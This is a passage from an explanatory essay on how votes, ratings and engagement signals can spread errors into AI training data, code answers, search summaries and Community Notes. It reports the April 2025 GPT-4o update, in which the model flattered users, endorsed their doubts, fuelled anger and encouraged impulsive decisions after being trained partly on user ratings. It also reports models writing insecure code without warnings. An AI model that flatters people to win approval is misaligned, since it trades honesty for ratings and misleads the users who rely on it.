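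Xing and colleagues also separated the effects of popularity and length. When they selected posts by popularity alone, training on popular posts gave a science score 16.6 points lower than training on ignored ones. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0 points. Length mattered more on the other two tests. Popularity therefore seems to be a sign, independent of length, that a post is less useful for training.

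The effect was much smaller in some of the other models. Qwen3 4B scored 86.4 on science after junk and 90.3 after the control posts, and its scores on long texts were nearly equal. The effect also depended on the amount of junk. When junk made up 20% of the extra training, Llama scored 71.2 on science, compared with 72.1 with none, and matched the control on long texts. Posts with more than 500 reactions made up about 3% of the text in the original collection. A random sample would therefore contain well below the share of popular posts that did visible harm, although random posts have problems of their own.

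"Brain rot" is also a dramatic name for the effect. About three quarters of the junk-trained model's errors on the science questions involved answering without any reasoning, compared with 30% for a model trained on posts that were merely short. Further training on instructions repaired only some of the damage.

The experiment measured skills, not whether the models had picked up false claims from the posts. Xing and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of misinformation, and all their results come from posts on one platform. The study is a reason to be careful about training on viral posts, but it gives little evidence about highly rated technical answers, which are usually longer and more useful than such posts.

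### Turning votes into rewards

Developers can also use votes to teach a model which of two answers is better. They take two answers to the same question, label the one with more votes as preferred, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label. The reward model gives each answer a score r. Its prediction is usually:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Li and Gao used for their threshold. If the reward model scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.5, it predicts a 62% chance that people prefer the correct one. If the wrong answer got more votes, training raises its score and lowers the correct answer's. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

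Public datasets contain many pairs of answers or comments ranked by user votes. A Stack Exchange dataset from the AI company Hugging Face scores answers by the logarithm of their votes and adds a point for acceptance, which makes acceptance worth about as much as doubling the votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit comments, keeps a pair only if the comment with more votes was posted later, so its lead can't be due to having had more time to collect votes. Pairing answers to the same question also removes the advantage of answers on popular pages, but neither step helps if readers can't spot an error.

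One mislabelled pair makes little difference to a large model, but a consistent pattern can make a big one. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a safe and an unsafe way to handle a certificate error, and the unsafe one has more votes in 600 of them. If the pairs have nothing else in common, the reward model fits them best by scoring the unsafe way higher by:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Developers usually add a penalty that stops the language model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the unsafe way over the safe one by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that used to write both equally often would end up with odds of about 58 to 1, so it would write the unsafe way in 98% of its answers even though only 60% of voters preferred it.

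The same arithmetic favours correct answers when most voters choose them. If voters split evenly, which is closer to Chen and colleagues' results for Java, the two scores are equal and the model learns nothing about safety from the votes. It would then keep whatever habits it had learned from the original text, including the insecure ones.

### Ratings from users and paid raters

Votes on old posts are only a substitute for opinions about the model's own answers. Developers can collect those opinions from paid raters or from users. OpenAI had a widely publicised failure with user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

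OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT‑4o made the model flatter users more. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

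The ratings were one of several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the case doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI calls this an early assessment.

It is clearer why OpenAI didn't stop the release. Before launch, it gave the new model to a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the user results. Both the training and the pre-launch checks were therefore based partly on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please them would do well on both. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if user tests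 look good.

Paid raters have more time and clearer instructions, but tone can mislead them too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were and asked people to judge them. Assertiveness affected how people judged the errors in an answer, and they preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies.

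This resembles the confidence heuristic in how people choose advisers, but training can also make the model more confident. The study offers preliminary evidence that it does. If so, raters could find it harder to spot errors in each new version, and their ratings would become a worse guide while developers relied on them more.

### Rewards from tests and proofs

Developers can avoid asking for opinions when software can check the result. In coding, the model writes a program, the system runs tests on it, and the model gets a reward only if the program passes. In mathematics, the system can compare the final answer with a known one, or a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof.

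Rewarding code for passing hidden tests solves several of the problems with votes. A confident tone doesn't increase the reward, no answer benefits from an early lead in votes, and an answer that crashes gets no reward, however many people would have liked it. Ben Allal and colleagues used hidden tests to evaluate their models, and these tests exposed the weakness of the star filter.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Ben Allal and colleagues describe them as a way to approximate whether two programs do the same thing. Lundblad's bug is so rare that 100 tests with random sizes in the kilobyte range would have only a 0.5% chance of catching it, so training on the results would reward the flawed code almost every time. A single test at 999,999 bytes would catch it, but the test writer has to think of that case.

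A test can miss a flaw even when it targets the right problem. If it attacked the flawed Node.js file server through curl, which by default removes "../" from URL paths before sending them, the server would pass and training would reward the flaw every time.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it would rule out a rare rounding error. But someone still has to specify what the program should do. If the specification requires the server to return the requested file but doesn't require that file to be in the public folder, the flawed server meets the specification and the proof is valid.

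For many requests, such as those for a clear explanation or a wise plan, no program can check whether the answer is good. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things it considers when choosing rewards. If no program can check correctness, the other signals have more influence. When a model writes a function and explains it, training might use a test result for the code but only a reader's opinion for the explanation, including the part that should say when the code fails.

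## Do language models repeat popular errors, and do the errors return to the web?

A model trained on a flawed page won't necessarily repeat the flaw. Its training data probably included better pages too, and later training may have stopped it from repeating the error. Researchers can test this by giving a model the beginning of a program that once had a known bug and checking whether it writes the same bug.

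### Old bugs, word for word

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each of 546 bugs, they gave each model the code before the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the original bug and the later fix. In one program, the original programmer had typed "p1" where the code needed "p2", and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

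| Model | Exact copies of the fix | Exact copies of the bug | Exact copies as a share of the model's buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 38% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57 | 42 | 29% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 31 | 27 | 23% |
| CodeGen 350M | 30 | 26 | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 34 | 18 | 15% |

According to the abstract, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the results for individual models support a slightly lower figure. The seven models' percentages average 37%, and 40% of the buggy lines across all models were exact copies. The study classified lines without running the code, counting a line as buggy if it matched the historical bug or resembled it more than the fix. The models reproduced the exact fix more often than the exact bug, 495 times compared with 415.

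A line of code can usually be wrong in many ways, so an exact match suggests that the model has memorised the original bug. But Defects4J has been a standard test since 2014, and researchers have copied it widely, so a model may have memorised its bugs from those copies. If so, the matches are weak evidence that models also memorise ordinary bugs that nobody has collected.

A second test by Guo and colleagues supports this objection. They ran GPT-4o and Gemma on newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen. Exact copies fell from 83% of GPT-4o's buggy lines in Defects4J to 21% in the newer set, while Gemma's share rose slightly, from 15% to 19%. Models may therefore make the same mistake as a person, without remembering it, in roughly a fifth of buggy lines. The comparison is rough because the two collections contain different programs, but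 GPT-4o probably memorized most of the lines it copied exactly in Defects4J.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on 16,899 one-statement bugs from popular Java projects. Codex and similar models wrote the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. The bugs that Codex repeated had also taken people longer to fix. One possible reason is that long-lived bugs have more time to spread into other projects and into training data, which would fit the idea that models repeat what is common. These bugs may also have survived because they look right, and a model could write such a bug without having seen it.

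### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

If models repeat Stack Overflow's errors, they should make the same mistakes when they answer the same questions. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) tested this in *Just another copy and paste?* by giving GPT-3.5 the Java questions from Chen and colleagues' study. They compared 108 pairs of snippets that compiled, one from Stack Overflow and one from GPT-3.5, using CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaws.

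ChatGPT's snippets had 248 flaws, 18% fewer than the 302 in Stack Overflow's. But slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one flaw (87 against 83), and the difference in flaws per snippet was not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the two sources were about equally risky.

The same types of flaw were most common in both the site's answers and those from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), led by weak encryption and weak hash functions. But only 25% of the specific flaws appeared in both an answer and ChatGPT's version of it, so ChatGPT wasn't reproducing the site's answers. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the code more often, and misused random number generators less often.

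### Do models warn people about flawed code?

Many people paste code into a chatbot to ask about something other than its security. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, gave 300 Stack Overflow questions containing insecure code to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. One asker wanted to know why stray characters appeared at the end of each web address. The code also switched off the certificate check with "verify=False". All three models explained the stray characters without mentioning the certificate.

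The models' answers included a warning about the flaw in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. This is poor, but most copies of the insecure certificate snippet on Stack Overflow had no warning either. The models' warnings usually gave more information than those of Stack Overflow users about the cause, the possible attack and the fix. Adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to the question helped somewhat. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and answers from newer ones may well include warnings more often.

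### Outdated library calls

Public code also contains a lot of advice that used to be right. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced the function torch.gels with torch.lstsq in 2019, then replaced that with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021. Training data drawn from years of public code probably includes all three, and the older ones have had longer to accumulate.

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, on 145 such replacements. When a model used either the old or the new function, it chose the old one 25% to 38% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts, 32% of which came from code that used the old function. In those prompts the models chose the old function 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% in prompts from up-to-date code. The models mostly matched the surrounding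 code, so a project with old code would tend to get more of it.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) still treats this as an open problem. It points out that a tool can replace an outdated call as the model writes it, but the model will suggest the same call again next time.

Something similar happens with library versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to note the version of each library they used. The models converged on a few popular releases. For numpy, a numerical library, 43% of the version numbers they gave were 1.24.3. The favoured releases were 9 to 31 months older than the models' knowledge cutoffs.

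Between 37% and 56% of the tasks had at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability. In most cases, the vulnerability had become public before the model's training data ended, so the model could have read about it. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them an external list of versions did.

These percentages exaggerate the everyday risk because the researchers only used libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library. Asking for version numbers also caused some of the problem. When the researchers asked for a separate list of required libraries instead, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of them, so the installer could fetch the latest release of the rest. The share of its tasks with a vulnerable version fell from 46% to 28%. Still, the convergence on the same old releases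 is among the clearest evidence so far that popularity affects model output.

### Do the models of 2026 still write the flawed version by default?

The best language models repeat popular errors much less than their predecessors. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to complete 119 short functions that each carried a security risk, without mentioning security. They ran every program twice, once to see if it worked and once with an input designed to attack it. For GPT-4o, 30% of the programs worked but were vulnerable to the attack. The figure was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, but 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

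In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 899 tasks and counted only programs that worked. Six percent of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Coding agents, which can work through a task in several steps, left about a third of their working programs insecure.

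These rates are far below the 95% that Akhoundali and colleagues found when they asked older chatbots for a file server, but newer models still produce that flaw, known as path traversal. When Santos de Moura and colleagues tested for it, only two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the insecure version in fewer than half of their working programs. The tests included only a few tasks for each type of flaw, so different tasks could change the exact rates a lot.

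Almost every model failed to prevent log injection. In this attack, a visitor sends text containing a line break, and the program copies the text into its log, where the second line looks like a genuine entry. A program can prevent this by removing line breaks, which is no harder than many things these models do correctly.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason models write vulnerable code. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), five models reviewed their own flawed programs and recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checking tool, and the models were GPT-4o and others of similar age. The result also means little unless we know how often the same models would call a secure program vulnerable.

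Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models' knowledge more thoroughly, with 6,382 questions about the principles of secure programming. Models that scored higher on the questions also wrote more secure code, but every model did better on the questions than on the code. That gap is hard to interpret, because answering a question with a fixed answer is easier than writing a working program, but it does show that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still fail to apply it in code.

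Asking a model again, or asking another model, will often produce the same flaw. Rahman and colleagues had each model write several programs for each task. For 86% of the insecure programs, all the model's other working programs for that task were insecure too. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a program was secure, and the choice of model only 6%.

### Imitation or the shortest route?

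*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools and found the same kinds of flaw in the same places. For example, every script that watched a folder for changes had a path traversal flaw. The paper suggests that the models converge on similar designs with the same weaknesses. As with the file server, this may be because they learned from the same public code, or because the flawed version is the shortest one that works.

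A comparison of programming languages by Santos de Moura and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. One task was to check a signed token, which a website might use to recognise a logged-in user. To be secure, the program must accept only one particular signing method. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the method before it will read a token, so almost every program named it.

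The request for Python programs that load YAML, a common format for settings, already included an unsafe loading function. Most programs used it, and 80% of the working ones were insecure. In JavaScript, where the usual loading function is safe, none of the working programs were insecure.

These results better fit the shortest-route explanation, in which a model writes whatever the language or the request makes easiest, whether or not it's safe. Popular examples could still matter, because they also tend to take the shortest route, and a model may have learned to do so by training on thousands of them. A direct test would compare two models trained identically, except that one's training data left out the flawed examples.

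Simple imitation also doesn't explain some new flaws. One task involved searching a text for a pattern. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain search, but the newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, which is written in a small language for describing text. This is more general but less secure, because an attacker can supply a pattern that takes an extremely long time to process.

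### Common falsehoods in text

The idea that models imitate popular errors in ordinary text goes back to *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

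This was a surprise because larger models normally know more. Lin and colleagues proposed that a model trained to predict text learns that a false belief often follows such a question, and that a larger model learns this better. To check, they made small changes that turned the questions into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those. However, they had chosen many of the original questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58% is a poor measure of how often GPT-3 was wrong in general.

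OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test after learning to predict text, but much better after further training on human feedback. The questions have been public since 2021, so a high score today could partly reflect memorized answers. They also cover famous misconceptions with many corrections online, so an obscure, uncorrected error would be a harder test.

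The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to a 1950s journal that printed "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next. Software that later digitised the pages read straight across both columns. The phrase reappeared decades later in papers by Iranian researchers, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

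When the three researchers asked language models to continue passages from the original papers, GPT-3 produced the phrase and the older GPT-2 did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. This is good evidence that a rare error can persist through several generations of models. Hardly anyone had read the phrase before, so an error evidently doesn't need to be popular to survive. It is less clear how many of the recent papers got the phrase from a model and how many got it from a bad translation.

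### Answers that search the web

Many AI systems now search the web before they answer. The system sends a query to a search engine and passes some of the top results to a language model, which writes the reply. The reply therefore depends on how the search engine ranks pages. If the system passes on the top ten pages and the correct one ranks twentieth, the model has to rely on those ten or on what it learned in training.

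In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to mix glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice matched an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Google acknowledged that its system had sometimes used sarcastic forum posts, and restricted the use of such material where it could mislead. Reddit readers would have seen the joke alongside the username and other comments, but the summary left those out and presented the advice as serious.

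*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) describes a later and much larger test, in which journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. The answers date from mid-2025. The test didn't separate errors in the search results from errors the models added, so it can't show how much of the problem came from ranking.

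### How much AI text goes back to the web?

The errors can return to the web only if people publish what models generate, and people do publish generated code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research that found flawed code from the assistant Copilot in public GitHub projects, and other work on ChatGPT's code in open-source software.

For its 2025 report *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the marketing company Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. By late 2024, about half of the new articles were mainly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. The true share may be lower, because detectors make mistakes and many large publishers keep their articles out of Common Crawl. Graphite also found that people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's results, so search engines seem to hold back much of the AI text, at least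 from readers.

The claim that the next models learn from it is partly an assumption. Common Crawl is a major source of training text, so developers certainly collect some of these pages, but they also filter them. The filters may even favour AI text, since the DataComp-LM filter was trained partly on OpenHermes 2.5, which consists mostly of answers written by GPT-4. Developers also train on AI text deliberately, for example on public code that a model has rewritten.

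Training on such text harms models under some conditions. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on the output of the one before, and rare material gradually disappeared. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added the new text to it, and the models did not deteriorate in this way. This is closer to the real web, where old pages mostly stay up. But both studies measured general quality, and nobody has followed one coding error from a popular page into a model, then into new public code, and then into a later model.

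### Fewer public questions

People now ask far fewer questions in public. Stack Overflow received more than 182,000 new questions a month in 2020 but no more than 18,239 in any month of 2025, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues, who attribute the fall partly to AI assistants. Hamer and colleagues report that the site was already down to about 2,700 questions a day, or roughly 80,000 a month, by February 2024.

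A programmer who finds an error in a chatbot's answer can tell the chatbot, but the next person who asks won't see the correction. On Stack Overflow, a comment stays under the answer for everyone, including the companies that collect the page for training. If fewer people visit the site, presumably fewer errors get corrected this way, but the figures count only new questions, not corrections to old answers. Some of the questions people no longer post may also have been repeats of ones the site had already answered.

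The loss is probably greatest for errors that people notice when they run the code, and for new libraries with few public answers. Public correction was already unreliable for hidden flaws, as with the Node.js file server, where readers' warnings went unheeded for years.

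## What happens when ranking uses signals other than engagement?

If search results help flawed code spread, putting secure code first should lead programmers to write safer software. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags tested this in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (2021). They measured how often Google led programmers to insecure code, then changed the order of the results and checked what other programmers wrote.

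### How often does Google lead to insecure code?

In the first study, 192 developers searched for help with three parts of an encryption task in Java: setting up the cipher, creating the key and creating a starting value. They used a Google search box built into the study and picked the result that seemed most relevant. Their 274 distinct queries produced 3,800 top-ten results.

In earlier work, the researchers had labelled Java encryption code from Stack Overflow as secure or insecure, so they applied those labels to the pages that appeared. They counted a page as insecure if its top answer contained insecure code, and as secure otherwise.

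The chance that one of the top three results led to insecure code was at least 22.8%, compared with 9.2% for secure code. These seem to be the chances of exactly one such result. By the same calculation, the chance of one or more insecure results is about 25%. The top three results matter because they got 79% of the clicks.

About 70% of the labelled results in Google's top ten were insecure, compared with 55% of the labelled pages relevant to these tasks. Google's ranking therefore somewhat favoured insecure pages, perhaps because they matched the queries better. About 90% of the results had no label, so the study can't show how safe Google's results were overall.

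### Reordering the results

In the second study, 218 developers wrote short Java programs for the same three tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 100 of them to the ordinary search and 118 to a re-ranked version that moved secure pages up and insecure ones down.

Complete secure examples got the biggest boost. A snippet can encrypt text safely but leave out how to create the key, and a reader who has to search again may end up on an insecure page. To find complete examples, the researchers grouped similar snippets and checked one from each group by hand. When they checked samples from the chosen groups, 81% of the examples for keys and 98% of those for starting values were complete, and none of the incomplete ones were insecure.

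Insecure pages made up 69% of the labelled results in the ordinary search and 17% in the re-ranked one. But being assigned to the re-ranked search did not significantly affect security by itself, and the benefit appeared only among people who searched a lot.

| Number of searches | Secure solutions out of 3, ordinary search | Secure solutions out of 3, re-ranked search |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 1.6 | 1.6 |
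| Above the median | 1.6 | 1.9 |

In the re-ranked group, searching more was linked to writing secure code and to writing code that worked, and both links were statistically significant. But participants chose how much to search, and those who searched more may have been more careful programmers. The control group provides some evidence against this explanation, because frequent searchers there did no better than others.

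In the re-ranked group, 19 people produced only one working program, compared with nine in the control group, and those 19 had searched unusually little. If weaker programmers who rarely search landed in the re-ranked group by chance, searching more would look more helpful there than it was. Dropout was also high, with only 192 of 991 people finishing the first study and 218 of 827 finishing the second.

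The experiment is encouraging, but it covers one narrow subject in one language, and the researchers already had labels. A search engine would need labels for far more code. Fischer and colleagues suggest using programs that scan code for known flaws and concentrating on the pages people visit most.

False alarms are the main risk, because they would push good pages down. DICOS, the scanner for Stack Overflow answers, had a precision of 11% on newer data. A search engine that relied on it would demote about eight safe answers for every insecure one. Fischer and colleagues say search companies would also need a fair process for telling site owners about a flaw and giving them time to fix it.

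Votes were still useful once insecure pages had been demoted. The researchers tried a simpler method that demoted insecure pages and ordered the secure ones by the vote score of their top answer. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order for security, this method scored 0.86, close to the full method's 0.89 and well above Google's 0.45. The ideal order came from the same labels, so these scores measure how well each method followed the labels and can't show whether the labels were right. Still, a site could keep using votes to find helpful answers and add only a separate security check.

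### Newer votes on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow changed how it uses its existing signals when it stopped pinning accepted answers. Users had asked for this almost every year since 2013. The company tested the change in 2021 as part of a project on outdated answers, and reported "no negative repercussions" when it made the change permanent the following week.

After this change, askers could no longer keep an answer on top, but old answers still had the lead they get from years of votes. Stack Overflow acknowledged that popular old answers rarely get enough downvotes to offset that lead.

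In June 2022, Stack Overflow (2022) added a sorting option for answers called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight. Suppose an old answer has a score of 1,000 but gained 5 points this year, while a newer answer has a score of 60 and gained 40 of those this year. Sorting by score puts the old answer first, but giving recent votes enough weight would put the newer one first. If an answer has no recent votes, Trending uses its ordinary score.

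The company expected Trending to help most with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript, and less with stable ones such as C. It should help when a library replaces a function, because readers will notice that the old code no longer works. It won't help with a bug that voters still miss. There are also fewer recent votes, so a small group could probably change the order more easily. The default order is still by score, so Trending affects only readers who choose it.

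### Do other signals drive users away?

Platforms have a commercial reason to be wary of replacing engagement metrics. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reviewed the evidence after a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases user retention.

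Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020. Over three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of views that went to "untrustworthy" content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This shows that going back to chronological order can increase the share of untrustworthy content people see. It doesn't show that engagement ranking itself favours trustworthy sources, because the usual feeds also contained measures to reduce low-quality content.

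Adding a quality score to engagement has worked better. Quality here means any trait a platform scores as desirable regardless of the viewer, such as being informative or free of clickbait. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

Facebook removed some quality scores from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that runs only two-week tests could therefore reject a change that would help it in the long run.

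Neither company was measuring correctness. Retention gives platforms a reason to reduce obvious junk, but much less reason to look for hidden mistakes.

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts, such as whether a post was "worth your time". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between its predicted answers and people's actual answers. Several said privately that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with higher retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

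Public evidence on misinformation is limited. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

When a platform ranks posts using surveys, the company still has a say in what counts as good because it chooses the questions. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion.

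Settings that let users hide or block content are harder to rely on. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users change such settings, and some people report posts strategically to harm a rival or a cause. Platforms have responded by limiting how much these signals count and by giving users trust scores.

### "Trust" and "distrust" buttons

A platform could also keep its buttons but use them to measure something more useful, such as whether people trust a post. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 people. In the first, 106 people saw 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true, and could react with any of four buttons.

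The table combines the average use of each button with how much more often people used it on the right kind of post. The last column shows how often a single click was correct, where guessing would give 50%.

| Button | Used on true posts | Used on false posts | Clicks that pointed the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 22% | 16% | 58% |
| Trust | 33% | 23% | 59% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% | 54% |
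| Distrust | 26% | 42% | 61% |

Globig and colleagues concluded that people used the new "trust" and "distrust" buttons more discerningly. This is clearly true of "distrust", but a "trust" click was hardly more informative than a "like". People just used "trust" more often than "like", which widened the gap in clicks between true and false posts.

In the second experiment, 288 other people chose which posts to share and then saw how others had reacted. Those who saw "trust" counts shared about 39% of the true posts and 22% of the false ones, compared with 37% and 29% for those who saw "like" counts. The word "trust" may have reminded participants to think about accuracy, in addition to any effect of the counts.

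The third experiment showed 391 people both positive and negative counts. When the counts were for "trust" and "distrust", people shared about 41% of the true posts and 31% of the false ones, compared with 33% and 28% when the counts were for "like" and "dislike". False posts made up a smaller proportion of what people shared with the "trust" and "distrust" counts, but people shared more of them.

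The simulated platforms also had no campaigners trying to mislead anyone. On a real platform, people could press "distrust" on accurate posts by their political opponents. A programmer who had just copied Lundblad's byte formatter without noticing its bug would also have good reason to press "trust".

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In X's Community Notes, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, which reduces the influence of political sides.

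Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original formula, named after the programme's first name. It predicts how user u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the system works out from past ratings. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side. The note's score, iₙ, is its helpfulness beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain, and must be at least 0.40.

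Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for every rater, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of 1 and −1. The scores below omit some technical penalties in the real system.

| | Helpful ratings, first camp | Helpful ratings, second camp | All ratings | Viewpoint fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

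For note A, the first camp's rating is 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1, and the second camp's is 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1. An earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown note A and hidden note B. The new formula shows note B and hides note A. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates the switch to March 2022.

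Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, found that people who saw the selected notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. In an earlier survey, agreement fell by 41% with notes chosen by the new formula and by 22% with notes chosen by the old rule. But Twitter had used that survey to choose the formula, so the 41% figure is probably too high.

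### Is agreement a good guide to truth?

Published notes are often accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals rated 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. But many notes rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so the programme doesn't show that a crowd could replace them.

Raters also seem to care about evidence. According to research cited in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.33, while links to strongly biased sources on either side made a helpful rating less likely.

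But the formula has no term for accuracy, so it can filter out a mistake that only one side believes, but not one that both sides share. If 70% of each camp thought a piece of insecure code was fine, the code would get the same score as note B. Political opponents have no reason to disagree about hidden bugs, so their agreement is of little use for finding them.

### Speed, effort and manipulation

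Community Notes often works too slowly to stop a post from spreading. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which a note reduced later reposts by about 46%. Notes that arrived within 12 hours had a slightly larger effect, and those that arrived after 47 hours had almost none. Helpful notes took 26 hours on average to arrive. Over four years, only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note got a public one.

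Wack and colleagues studied which posts don't get a public note. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines that had proposed notes, and asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Posts with easily checked claims got a public note 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for posts whose claims were both plausible and hard to check.

Hard claims got about as many notes as easy ones, but fewer people rated those notes. The best note on the hardest claims got about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest ones. This looks much like Graham's Fluff Principle, in which the items that are easiest to judge get the most votes. The measure of difficulty was noisy, because the two people who judged each post often disagreed. The notes on hard claims also had slightly fewer sources. Wack and colleagues used a language model with web search to check whether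 the hard claims were simply more likely to be true, and found no sign that they were.

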